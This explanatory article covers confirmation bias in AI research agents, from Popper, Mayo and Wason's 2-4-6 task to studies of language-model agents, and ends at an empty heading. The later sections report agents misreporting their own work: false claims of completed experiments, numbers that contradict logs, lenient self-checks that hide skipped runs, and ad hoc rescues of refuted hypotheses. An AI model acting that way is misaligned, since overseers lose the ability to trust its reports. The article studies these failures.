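# Designing AI research agents that try to refute their own findings

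## What does it mean for a research agent to seek disconfirmation?

A research agent seeks disconfirmation when it chooses tests that its hypothesis would probably fail if the hypothesis were false, and then accepts the result as evidence for or against the hypothesis. A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter, a literature search or laboratory equipment, and carries out some or all of a scientific study. The trained language model is called the base model, and the software around it, which sets the prompts, tools, roles and order of steps, is called the scaffold. These agents now propose hypotheses, run experiments and write papers with little human help. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, read or report evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, is a well-known risk for human scientists, and automation does not remove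 it.

One such agent is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with university partners to do machine-learning research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes its work in four phases. It collects research ideas, each with an experimental plan, and discards those too close to published work. It then writes and runs the code, trying many versions and carrying the best-performing version from each stage to the next. It drafts the paper from its own notes and plots, and an automated reviewer scores the draft. The team picked three manuscripts and submitted them to a workshop at a leading conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and one of the three manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold.

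A successor, *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), uses separate agents to propose an idea and to test it. An ideation agent, which may read but not run experiments, writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a list of checks. An execution agent then writes candidate programs and scores them, and a new program replaces the current best only if it runs correctly and scores strictly higher. Other agents later run ablations, removing parts of the winning program one at a time to see what each contributed, and an auditing agent looks for claims in the manuscript that go beyond the data.

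*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent at Google beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems. The paper's audit re-runs the released code to confirm each reported number and compares the written method with the program. This is reproduction, which repeats the same analysis on the same data, and it catches invented numbers and misdescribed methods. A claim can pass this audit and still be false, for instance because the agent tried many ideas and kept the one that fit by chance. Catching that error requires a test whose result has a real chance of contradicting the claim.

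### Tests that could have gone wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on such tests. He argued that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, though a thousand white swans cannot prove it, so a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his favourite contrast, between physics and psychoanalysis. In 1919 Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun bends starlight during an eclipse. Einstein's and Newton's theories predicted different amounts, so at least one had to fail. Psychoanalysis could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who rescues one by the same hidden desire, so no behaviour counted against it. A theory earns what Popper called corroboration by surviving a severe test, one whose predicted result was very improbable given earlier knowledge. He denied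 that corroboration makes a theory even probably true, and critics such as Wesley Salmon asked why anyone should then rely on a corroborated theory to predict anything.

In *Strong Inference*, the biophysicist John Platt (1964) turned the idea into a routine for scientists: write down several rival hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it cleanly, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. For example, after Watson and Crick proposed the double helix, biologists could ask whether the two strands separate or stay together when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes of different density and found that the strands separate. Platt took the insistence on several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who thought that a scientist with only one grows fond of it like a parent and starts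 pressing the facts to fit.

Platt also claimed that this routine explains why molecular biology and particle physics moved faster than other fields, but a later review, *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, records severe criticism of the article's history and its idealised picture of those fields. The routine does not depend on the history, and a machine has followed something close to it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls Adam, a robot for yeast genetics from the 2000s, which held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to discriminate among them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. By contrast, an agent that searches for the highest-scoring program compares programs without testing its explanation of why the winner won against other explanations. Ablations come closest to testing that explanation.

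Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the most exact version of the requirement. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) holds that data warrant a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. The second condition is the more important one, and Mayo (2018) illustrates it with a scandal at Duke University, where clinical trials relied on a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would help a given patient. The model had passed a check that was very unlikely to reveal its flaws. A student revealed that the developers had kept only the samples that fitted the model best and had dropped more than half of the original ones. When outside researchers kept the training and test data apart, the model did no better than chance.

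Severity in this sense is a property of the test procedure, not of the tester's attitude. Mayo says that a sincere effort to find flaws is not enough, so prompting an agent to be sceptical does not make its tests severe.

Some statisticians reject the second condition. Under the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians hold, the evidence depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data, not on what else the researcher tried. Mayo replies that one can always construct a rival hypothesis that fits the data perfectly after the fact, and that comparing likelihoods gives it as much support as if it had been stated in advance. A Bayesian can answer by giving that hypothesis a low prior probability, but then somebody has to know that it was constructed to fit the data. With an agent, both camps need the trace, the full record of its messages, code, logs and intermediate results.

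### When a prediction fails, what has failed?

Popper's account has a well-known difficulty, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the logician W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, background theory and the absence of human error. When the prediction fails, the fault may lie in the hypothesis or in any of these assumptions. For example, when astronomers found Uranus off its predicted course, they kept Newton's laws and proposed that there was an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Popper accepted such rescues because they produced a new prediction that could itself have failed. He ruled out ad hoc rescues, which explain the failure away and predict nothing further.

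One of an agent's auxiliary assumptions is that its own code is correct. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among The AI Scientist's common failures, and King counts telling a failed theory from a failed experiment among the abilities that more autonomous systems still need. When an agent's new method performs worse than the baseline, the method may be poor or the code may have a bug, and the agent is right to check for bugs. But if it checks only after unwelcome results, the bugs that favour its hypothesis will remain.

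Popper's rule against ad hoc explanations applies fairly directly to research agents. An agent can reasonably blame a failed result on a bug if that explanation leads to a checkable prediction, for instance that the fixed program will also reproduce a known result it previously got wrong. The explanation is ad hoc if the agent just changes settings until the score rises and then calls the earlier runs broken.

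### Four places where confirmation enters

A research agent can favor its own hypothesis when it chooses tests, interprets evidence, chooses an analysis and reports results. An agent that tests its hypothesis only on cases where it expects the hypothesis to hold has made a mistake before it collects any data. Peter Wason's number-rule experiment is the classic demonstration of this habit in people.

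An agent can also run a good test and misread the result. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unexpected conductivity measurement in a battery material. The measurement might mean that the assumed mechanism is wrong, but the paper says that current systems discard it as noise. It attributes this to the training text, because journals mostly publish conclusions and leave out failed attempts and abandoned ideas. It also cites simulations by Ding and Li (2025) in which language models extended known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. The simulations are evidence of the behaviour, but the training-text explanation, though plausible, is supported only by argument.

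Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed that the choice of analysis can determine whether an agent finds an association. They gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices about weighting, exclusions, adjustment and how to construct the outcome. The first agent reported that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second reported no evidence of an association (p = 0.855).

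The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, so it contains the first agent's estimate. The second agent had picked an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect the first one reported, and a null result from a weak test refutes very little. Fa and Culjak also told each agent what to conclude, so their demonstration shows how much freedom the analysis choices leave to reach a chosen conclusion, but it doesn't show how often an agent would exploit that freedom unprompted.

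The last step is reporting, which can undermine all the earlier ones if it is selective. Mayo notes that the statistician R. A. Fisher traced the saying that statistics can prove anything to the practice of presenting only selected data. Human scientists have developed safeguards against these problems, including preregistration (a timestamped plan written before the results are known), Registered Reports (papers that journals judge on question and methods alone) and adversarial collaboration (a study that opponents design together).

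### What repeated tries do to the error rate

A worked example shows how much harm the choice of analysis can do. A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that there is no effect. Declaring an effect when there is none is a Type I error, and α is the permitted rate of such errors. Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect.

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with power 0.8 and α = 0.05. It detects 80 of the 100 true effects, and 45 of the 900 false hypotheses (5%) pass by chance. So 125 hypotheses look confirmed and 36% of them are false, even though the agent ran every test correctly.

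If the agent makes ten independent tries at each hypothesis and reports a success when any one of them is significant, a false hypothesis has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of being reported. The agent would then report about 361 false positives along with practically all of the 100 true hypotheses.

| Independent tries per hypothesis | Chance that a false hypothesis passes | False positives | True positives | False share of all positives |
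|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 2 | 10% | 88 | 96 | 48% |
| 5 | 23% | 204 | 100 | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 361 | 100 | 78% |

In Mayo's terms, a false hypothesis would fail one honest test 95% of the time, but would fail the ten-try procedure only 60% of the time. The resulting papers can look identical, even in their p-values.

Ten analyses of one dataset, however, share the same people and the same sampling error, so their results are correlated and the false alarm rate rises less than it would if they were independent. If all ten always gave the same result, the rate would stay at 5%. Real cases fall between 5% and 40%, depending on how much the analyses differ.

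The share of false positives among significant results also depends on what fraction of the hypotheses were true to begin with. With a single try at the same power and α, false positives outnumber true ones once fewer than one hypothesis in 17 is true. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) generalizes this into a threshold, under which a significant result warrants acceptance only if the test is strong enough for how rare true hypotheses are. An agent that produces hundreds of speculative ideas could easily fail to meet it.

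### Why cheap analysis makes this pressing

Time used to limit how many analyses human researchers could try. Fa and Culjak argue that agents remove this limit because one more analysis now takes almost no time. They contrast this with programming, where agents also iterate quickly but each version has to run and pass its tests, so iteration eliminates wrong programs. When the observations are fixed, another analysis usually adds another plausible explanation, and there are no new measurements to rule any of them out.

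The contrast is sharper for epidemiology than for machine learning, where an agent can generate fresh data by running its own experiments. Even there, a system that keeps the highest-scoring of many programs will tend to overrate the winner, since part of a top score is usually luck. The remedy is to score the winner again on holdout data, which the search never used. When Lange and colleagues' system drafts a task, it checks that the search and the final evaluation use separate data, but the final evaluation is optional.

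Scientists have often skipped serious attempts at refutation because these took time that could have gone into the next paper. Fa and Culjak reason that an agent that can produce an analysis with little effort can attack it with equally little, and they would not treat a result as complete without the best available attempt to refute it. The number of attempts also has to be taken into account, because ten independent checks that each have power 0.8 would wrongly refute about 89% of true claims if a single failure were enough.

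An agent reanalysing the health survey might show that the link between vitamin D and depression is fragile, or that it disappears once the analysis adjusts for some other factor. But no number of reanalyses can establish whether taking vitamin D relieves depression, because that requires a randomised trial.

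## Do AI agents look for evidence against their own hypotheses?

Most of the language models that researchers have tested look for evidence against their hypotheses, but less often than they test cases they expect to fit. As agents, they often fail to use the evidence they collect. Telling a model to look for counter-evidence usually helps, though it has made some models less accurate. Much of this research builds on Peter Wason's number-rule experiment, where it is easy to see which tests could refute a guess.

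### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them the numbers fit a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students wrote other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", which is much broader than the rules that 2, 4, 6 brings to mind.

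Suppose a student guesses that the numbers go up by two. She tries 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, and Wason says yes to both. He would have said yes whether the true rule was hers or his, so she hasn't learned which is right. If she tries 2, 4, 7 instead, her guess predicts a no, so when Wason says yes, she learns that her guess is wrong. A set such as 6, 4, 2 doesn't fit her guess either, but Wason says no, as she predicted, so this test doesn't rule her guess out.

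One student announced that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. After hearing that this was wrong, the student tried 6, 10, 14, then 7, 11, 15, then 2, 25, 48, all of which fit the rejected rule. The student then announced that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two, which is the same rule in other words.

Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets incompatible with the student's stated reasons by the number compatible with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six and 0.24 among the 22, 15 of whom tried no incompatible sets. The six also tested more sets before announcing a rule, averaging eight, while the 22 averaged fewer than four.

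### When testing an expected success is enough

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to calling this behaviour confirmation bias. In their account people follow a "positive test strategy", which means that they test cases where their hypothesis predicts a yes. Such a test can refute the hypothesis in some situations, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Their examples, all for the guess "increases by two", show the difference:

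| True rule | A set that fits the guess and refutes it | A set that breaks the guess and refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | None exists | 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 | None exists |

Wason designed his task to match the first row, where the guess is too narrow and only a set that doesn't fit the guess can expose the error. In the last row, the guess is too broad, and someone who tried only sets that don't fit it would never discover the error.

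The objection therefore holds when a hypothesis may claim too much, as research claims often do. If an agent believes that a training method improves every image classifier, it can refute this by trying the method on one more classifier, even though it expects success. But suppose the agent credits a gain to a new component when any extra training time would have produced the same gain. That hypothesis is too narrow, and the agent won't discover the mistake by testing the component again and seeing more gains. It has to run the extra training without the component, where it expects no gain.

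A ratio like Wason's shows which kind of test someone chose. It also measures how severe the tests were, but only when guesses tend to be too narrow.

### Language models on the same task

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task for language models. Each episode starts with three numbers that fit a hidden rule. The model states its guess, proposes a new set, learns whether the set fits, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. The test data contain 16 rules, such as "all negative" or "contains a prime", each with five starting sets, for a total of 80 episodes. Every starting set also fits three other rules in the data, so the model can't identify the rule from the starting set alone.

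A second model turned each guess into a short program, and running that program on the next proposed set showed whether the two were compatible. The measure of bias is

I:C = Σ Iₑ / Σ Cₑ

where Iₑ and Cₑ are the numbers of incompatible and compatible tests in episode e, up to the first correct guess, and both sums run over all episodes. A lower ratio means more confirmation bias. The lowest ratio under the ordinary instructions was 0.14, at which about one test in eight went against the model's current guess.

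The team then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the last example, imagine a set with the opposite feature, and test that set. Dual-Goal asks the model to find two rules at once, one for DAX sets, which fit the hidden rule, and one for MED sets, which do not. Klayman and Ha explain why this wording helped people in a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues. The participants ran even fewer tests that they expected to fail, but they treated MED as its own hypothesis and looked for examples of it, which led them to test sets they would otherwise have skipped.

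The table gives the share of episodes solved, with the I:C ratio in brackets. "Thinking" means the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The paper counts eleven models, but three Qwen3 models appear twice, once in each mode.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
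| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, thinking | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
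| QwQ-32B, thinking | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

Under the ordinary instructions, every ratio is below 1, so every model ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. GPT-4o solved 11% of its episodes, each time with its first guess, so its tests never led it from a wrong first guess to the correct rule.

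Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those averages match only the six thinking configurations. Without thinking, average success rose from 19% to 25% under Think-in-Opposites and fell to 13% under Dual-Goal. Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B all did worse under Dual-Goal, although Llama's ratio went up. Qwen3-32B did worst, solving an episode only when its first guess happened to be right. Keeping track of two rules may be too much for a model that has to answer without thinking first, but the experiment did not test this.

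### Does the ratio explain the success?

Models with higher ratios generally solved more episodes, and Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that reducing the bias can improve performance. But thinking mode raised the success of all three Qwen3 models even though their ratios fell (from 0.35 to 0.15 for Qwen3-8B). A model can evidently get better at the task by reasoning better about the answers it receives, without choosing tests that are more likely to contradict its hypothesis.

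The ratio also has the weakness that Klayman and Ha identified, which is that a test compatible with a guess can still refute it. Some of the hidden rules are narrow, such as "all three numbers are cubes". If a model guesses "at least one number is odd" and tries 1, 2, 3, the test counts as compatible, but the answer is no, which refutes the guess. Failure can also lower the ratio, because an unsolved episode contributes all 45 tests, while a solved one contributes only those before the first correct guess. A weak model's ratio therefore mostly reflects its behavior after it gets stuck.

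In a smaller experiment, the thinking Qwen3 models received a list of twelve candidate rules, were told that each was equally likely, and could run four tests. Think-in-Opposites about doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05, but the success rate stayed at 79% for one and rose from 77% to 79% for the other. Even without that prompt, all three models had much higher ratios when they had a list than when they didn't. This fits Platt's advice to write down several rival hypotheses before designing an experiment, but it is only suggestive, because a list that contains the right answer makes the task easier in other ways.

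The success measure is also lenient. An episode counts as solved if any guess is right, even if the model later abandons it, whereas a research agent has to decide which of its guesses to report.

### Training the habit in

A prompt has to be included every time, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train the behaviour into the model. They ran a teacher model with the Think-in-Opposites prompt on 1,600 training episodes and collected its 72,000 test turns. They then trained a student model to produce the same turns under the ordinary instructions. The rules in the training data differed from those in the evaluation data.

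Training Qwen3-32B on its own prompted outputs raised its success rate from 41% to 64%. The same method raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 21% to 35%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Training Qwen3-8B on Qwen3-32B's prompted outputs instead raised its rate to 59%. Part of that gain came from the stronger teacher, since training on Qwen3-32B's ordinary outputs alone raised the rate to 44%.

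The team also tried the trained models on the Blicket test, a game that psychologists devised to study how children learn about causes. Some of the objects in a room switch on a machine, and the player has to work out which objects matter and by what rule. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% with training, but the untrained model reached 86% with a version of Think-in-Opposites written for the game. Qwen3-8B's improvements were small and could easily be due to chance.

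In mathematics the pattern reversed, and only the smaller model clearly gained. The models attempted competition problems and got up to five more tries after a wrong answer. After training, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems on one set, up from 33%, and 40% on a harder set, up from 30%. The experimenters told the model whenever its answer was wrong, so the result concerns its readiness to abandon a refuted answer and does not show that it would look for the refutation itself.

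### Agents on laboratory problems

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains, which are much closer to research than number games are. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mostly carries out a known procedure. In others it must form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the ions in a solution or to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The study combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds.

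To study how the agents reasoned, the team turned a sample of traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment or a commitment to an answer. It then linked the steps, for instance from a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, or from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. A program searched the graphs for patterns. Evidence with no link to any later step counted as ignored, and a contradiction that led to a new hypothesis counted as refutation-driven revision.

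Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 26%. In 53% they stated a hypothesis they never tested, and in only 7% did they run several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum for that structure showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that this ruled out an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. This is an ad hoc rescue in Popper's sense, because the agent blamed an auxiliary assumption without testing any consequences of that explanation.

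The headline figures need care because they count traces in which a pattern occurs at least once. The 68% figure is the share of traces in which an agent ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence ignored. Agents also have more chances to ignore evidence in longer traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and called the most tools, ignored some evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. But it also revised after a refutation more often, in 41% of traces compared with 13%. The labelling rules treat every tool output as evidence, so even an unneeded routine status message can count as ignored evidence. That may be why the rate was higher on procedural tasks (82%) than on hypothesis-driven ones (60%).

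The 26% figure does not measure how often agents revised their hypotheses when they should have, because an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. A more direct measure is how often agents left contradictions unresolved, which happened in 8% to 24% of traces, depending on the model.

The labels may also be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own traces as well as those of the other two models. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels in a sample of 25 traces, but they seem to have judged only the labels and links it had produced. The finding that agents ignored evidence depends on missing links, and this check would not catch a link that the labeller failed to draw. The labeller also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it was likely to miss cases where an agent used evidence much later. One passage in the paper's appendix gives the rate of refutation-driven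 revision as only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, which conflicts with the paper's table. These problems make the percentages rough, although the individual examples are convincing.

### Is it true that a better scaffold cannot help?

Ríos-García and colleagues give two main arguments that the fault lies in the base model and that scaffold engineering alone cannot fix it.

The statistical analysis predicted which runs would succeed, using each model's scores on questions that tested its knowledge and reasoning in each domain, along with the task, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this analysis explained, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

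But the share of variance that scaffolds explain depends on how much they differ, and these two are similar. Both run the model in the same loop and differ mainly in how it writes its actions. ReAct has the model write its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, while the other uses the provider's structured format for tool calls. The 1.5% shows that this difference hardly matters, but it doesn't measure the effect of making an agent name a rival hypothesis or giving a second agent the job of refuting the first. The paper's limitations section states that planners and multi-agent debate were excluded and that the scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve.

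For the second argument, the team copied part of an earlier run into an agent's history and let the agent continue from there. They copied either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, from a run that had succeeded or one that had failed. On procedural tasks, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, the first one or two steps of a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. When agents had to identify ions or molecular structures, early steps did not help, and the success rate rose only when agents received almost the whole solution. Copying almost all of a failed run cut the success rate on these two tasks to 12% or less.

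This shows that agents do not learn to finish a hard investigation from being given a good start. However, the experiment measured whether agents succeeded, and a copied history does not require an agent to test anything. The harm from failed histories suggests that a scaffold could start a fresh attempt without the old record.

*Failing to Falsify* provides direct evidence against the strong form of the conclusion. Prompts are part of the scaffold, and adding a few sentences to them raised the success rate of thinking models by 12 to 15 percentage points, though only on a toy task. The study's training results support the other half of the argument, that training can change how a model tests its guesses. Newer models have replaced all three that Ríos-García and colleagues tested, so the percentages they reported describe an earlier generation.

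### When someone suggests a wrong answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models, several of them newer. They built small collections of documents about invented people and events so that no model could already know the answers. An agent had eight actions in total to search a collection by keyword and open documents. In half of the runs, the user said they believed a wrong name was the answer but were not sure, and asked the agent to check. The collections held documents for both the right name and the wrong one.

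The table shows how much the suggestion reduced performance, in percentage points. The last two columns give the fall in the share of runs where a search returned evidence for the right answer, and in the share where the agent opened such evidence. A negative number means a slight rise. The table omits Claude Fable 5, which had too many missing responses for a fair comparison.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Fall in finding counter-evidence | Fall in opening counter-evidence |
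|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Three models lost no detectable accuracy, so not every model has this weakness. The others failed at different steps. The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, perhaps because they searched for the suggested name and the keyword search returned documents about that name. Qwen3-Next usually found the evidence but often did not open it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened it in nearly as many runs as before but still gave wrong answers more often.

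Xiao and Yu then added an instruction for the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. Both GPT-5.6 models became more accurate. The share of runs in which Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence rose by 22.5 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. Sonnet 4.6, which had not needed help, stayed about the same. MiniMax's share of runs with counter-evidence opened rose by 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

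MiniMax mainly had trouble using the evidence. Even after opening a document that supported the right answer, it appeared to give the suggested wrong one 45% of the time. An instruction to collect more evidence does not obviously address that. Yet GLM-5 also failed mainly after opening the evidence, and the same instruction raised its accuracy by 30 points while barely changing what it opened. It would be hard to predict from the table which model the instruction would harm, so anyone who adds one like it to an agent should measure final accuracy as well as how much counter-evidence the agent reads. Xiao and Yu describe these instruction tests as exploratory.

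A user supplied the wrong hypothesis in these runs, so a model that accepted it may have been deferring to the user instead of favouring its own idea. When the agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects on accuracy were smaller and less consistent.

An agent's earlier work can also keep it on an unproductive line of search. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten search steps that led to a dead end, and compared this with an equally long history of irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after the irrelevant history, but in only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models also switched less often after the dead end, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Telling the agents that a previous assistant had done the work made no detectable difference. A second agent that receives the first one's full record may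 therefore continue in the same direction, even if it is told that another agent did the work.

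## How often do the results that research agents report fail when checked?

In a test from October 2026, 114 of 135 papers written by research agents failed when checked against the code and logs behind them. The agents seldom invented numbers. More often, they attached a real number to the wrong experiment or claimed work they had not done. Other studies found that some agents mistook a lucky run for an improvement or kept a conclusion after finding evidence against it.

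### Follow-up papers on 15 open problems

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all from US Department of Energy laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished research directions in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Because nobody knows the answers, the team graded papers against criteria rather than a known solution. Each scientist stated what a good follow-up would have to establish, a language model turned this into detailed criteria, and the scientists corrected them line by line.

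Nine agents, each built on a different model, wrote one paper per problem. For each problem, an agent received the original paper with its code and data, the research direction, and all the requirements, and had to hand in a new paper with its code and logs. The agents had no time limit, and when one stopped early, the team restarted it so that it could review and improve its work.

A grading agent running OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra then checked three conditions:

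- Integrity means that the numbers trace to the logs, the described method matches the code, and the agent did the work it claims.
- Completeness means that the submission contains every required file and record.
- Sufficiency means that the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

All 135 papers failed on sufficiency, 134 on completeness and 114 on integrity. The table shows how much the agents differed.

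| Model | Integrity criteria met | Papers meeting all integrity criteria (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of them | Papers meeting at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
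| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A paper can fail on sufficiency without reporting anything false. Some success conditions require a new method to beat the old one by a certain margin, and an honest paper may report that it didn't. In one run, GPT-5.6-Sol's method missed its target for data efficiency and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged these results and centered the paper on them. Lee and colleagues count this as insufficient backtracking, because the agent stopped instead of trying another approach. It may have given up too early, but it did accept evidence against its own method. The integrity figures are the relevant ones for judging whether to believe the results.

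The most common integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Only two papers presented hard-coded values as computed results.

The team also read 64 of the traces and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one of them, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that all experiments had finished, but the program took its list of experiments from the same launch script. It therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The check could not have revealed the omission, so it was not a severe test in Mayo's sense.

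In MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, Chen and colleagues found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of cases, as Lee and colleagues note.

### What strict grading does to the figures

The headline result depends on counting a paper as failing a condition if it fails a single criterion. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed the grades and counted 2,376 integrity criteria across the 135 papers, or about 18 per paper. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria, only 40% of its papers would meet them all. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of its criteria overall, but only 4 of its 15 papers passed.

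Lee and colleagues also report a more lenient grade that requires a paper to meet 90% of the criteria, which usually allows just one failure out of about 18. Under this grade, the number of failing papers drops from 114 to 104, but six agents still have no passing paper. The strict rule doesn't explain those six agents' zeros, since they failed a third or more of their criteria, but it does make a large difference for the three stronger agents.

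Strict grading also ignores how serious a failure is. One paper reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine, and another reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Either error is enough to fail a paper, as an invented experiment would be. Many human papers would probably fail too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values from the other statistics in a psychology paper, found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers it examined. Nobody graded human follow-ups under the same rules, so the 114 failures don't measure how much worse agents are than scientists.

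Another gap is that the human validation of the grading agent did not cover whether the papers' numbers matched the logs. The original scientists each read three of the new papers without knowing which agent had written them, and answered questions about whether each paper had achieved its research goal, its weaknesses and its scientific quality. The grading agent agreed with all 41 of their judgments on whether a paper had achieved its goal.

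### Invented numbers or misplaced ones?

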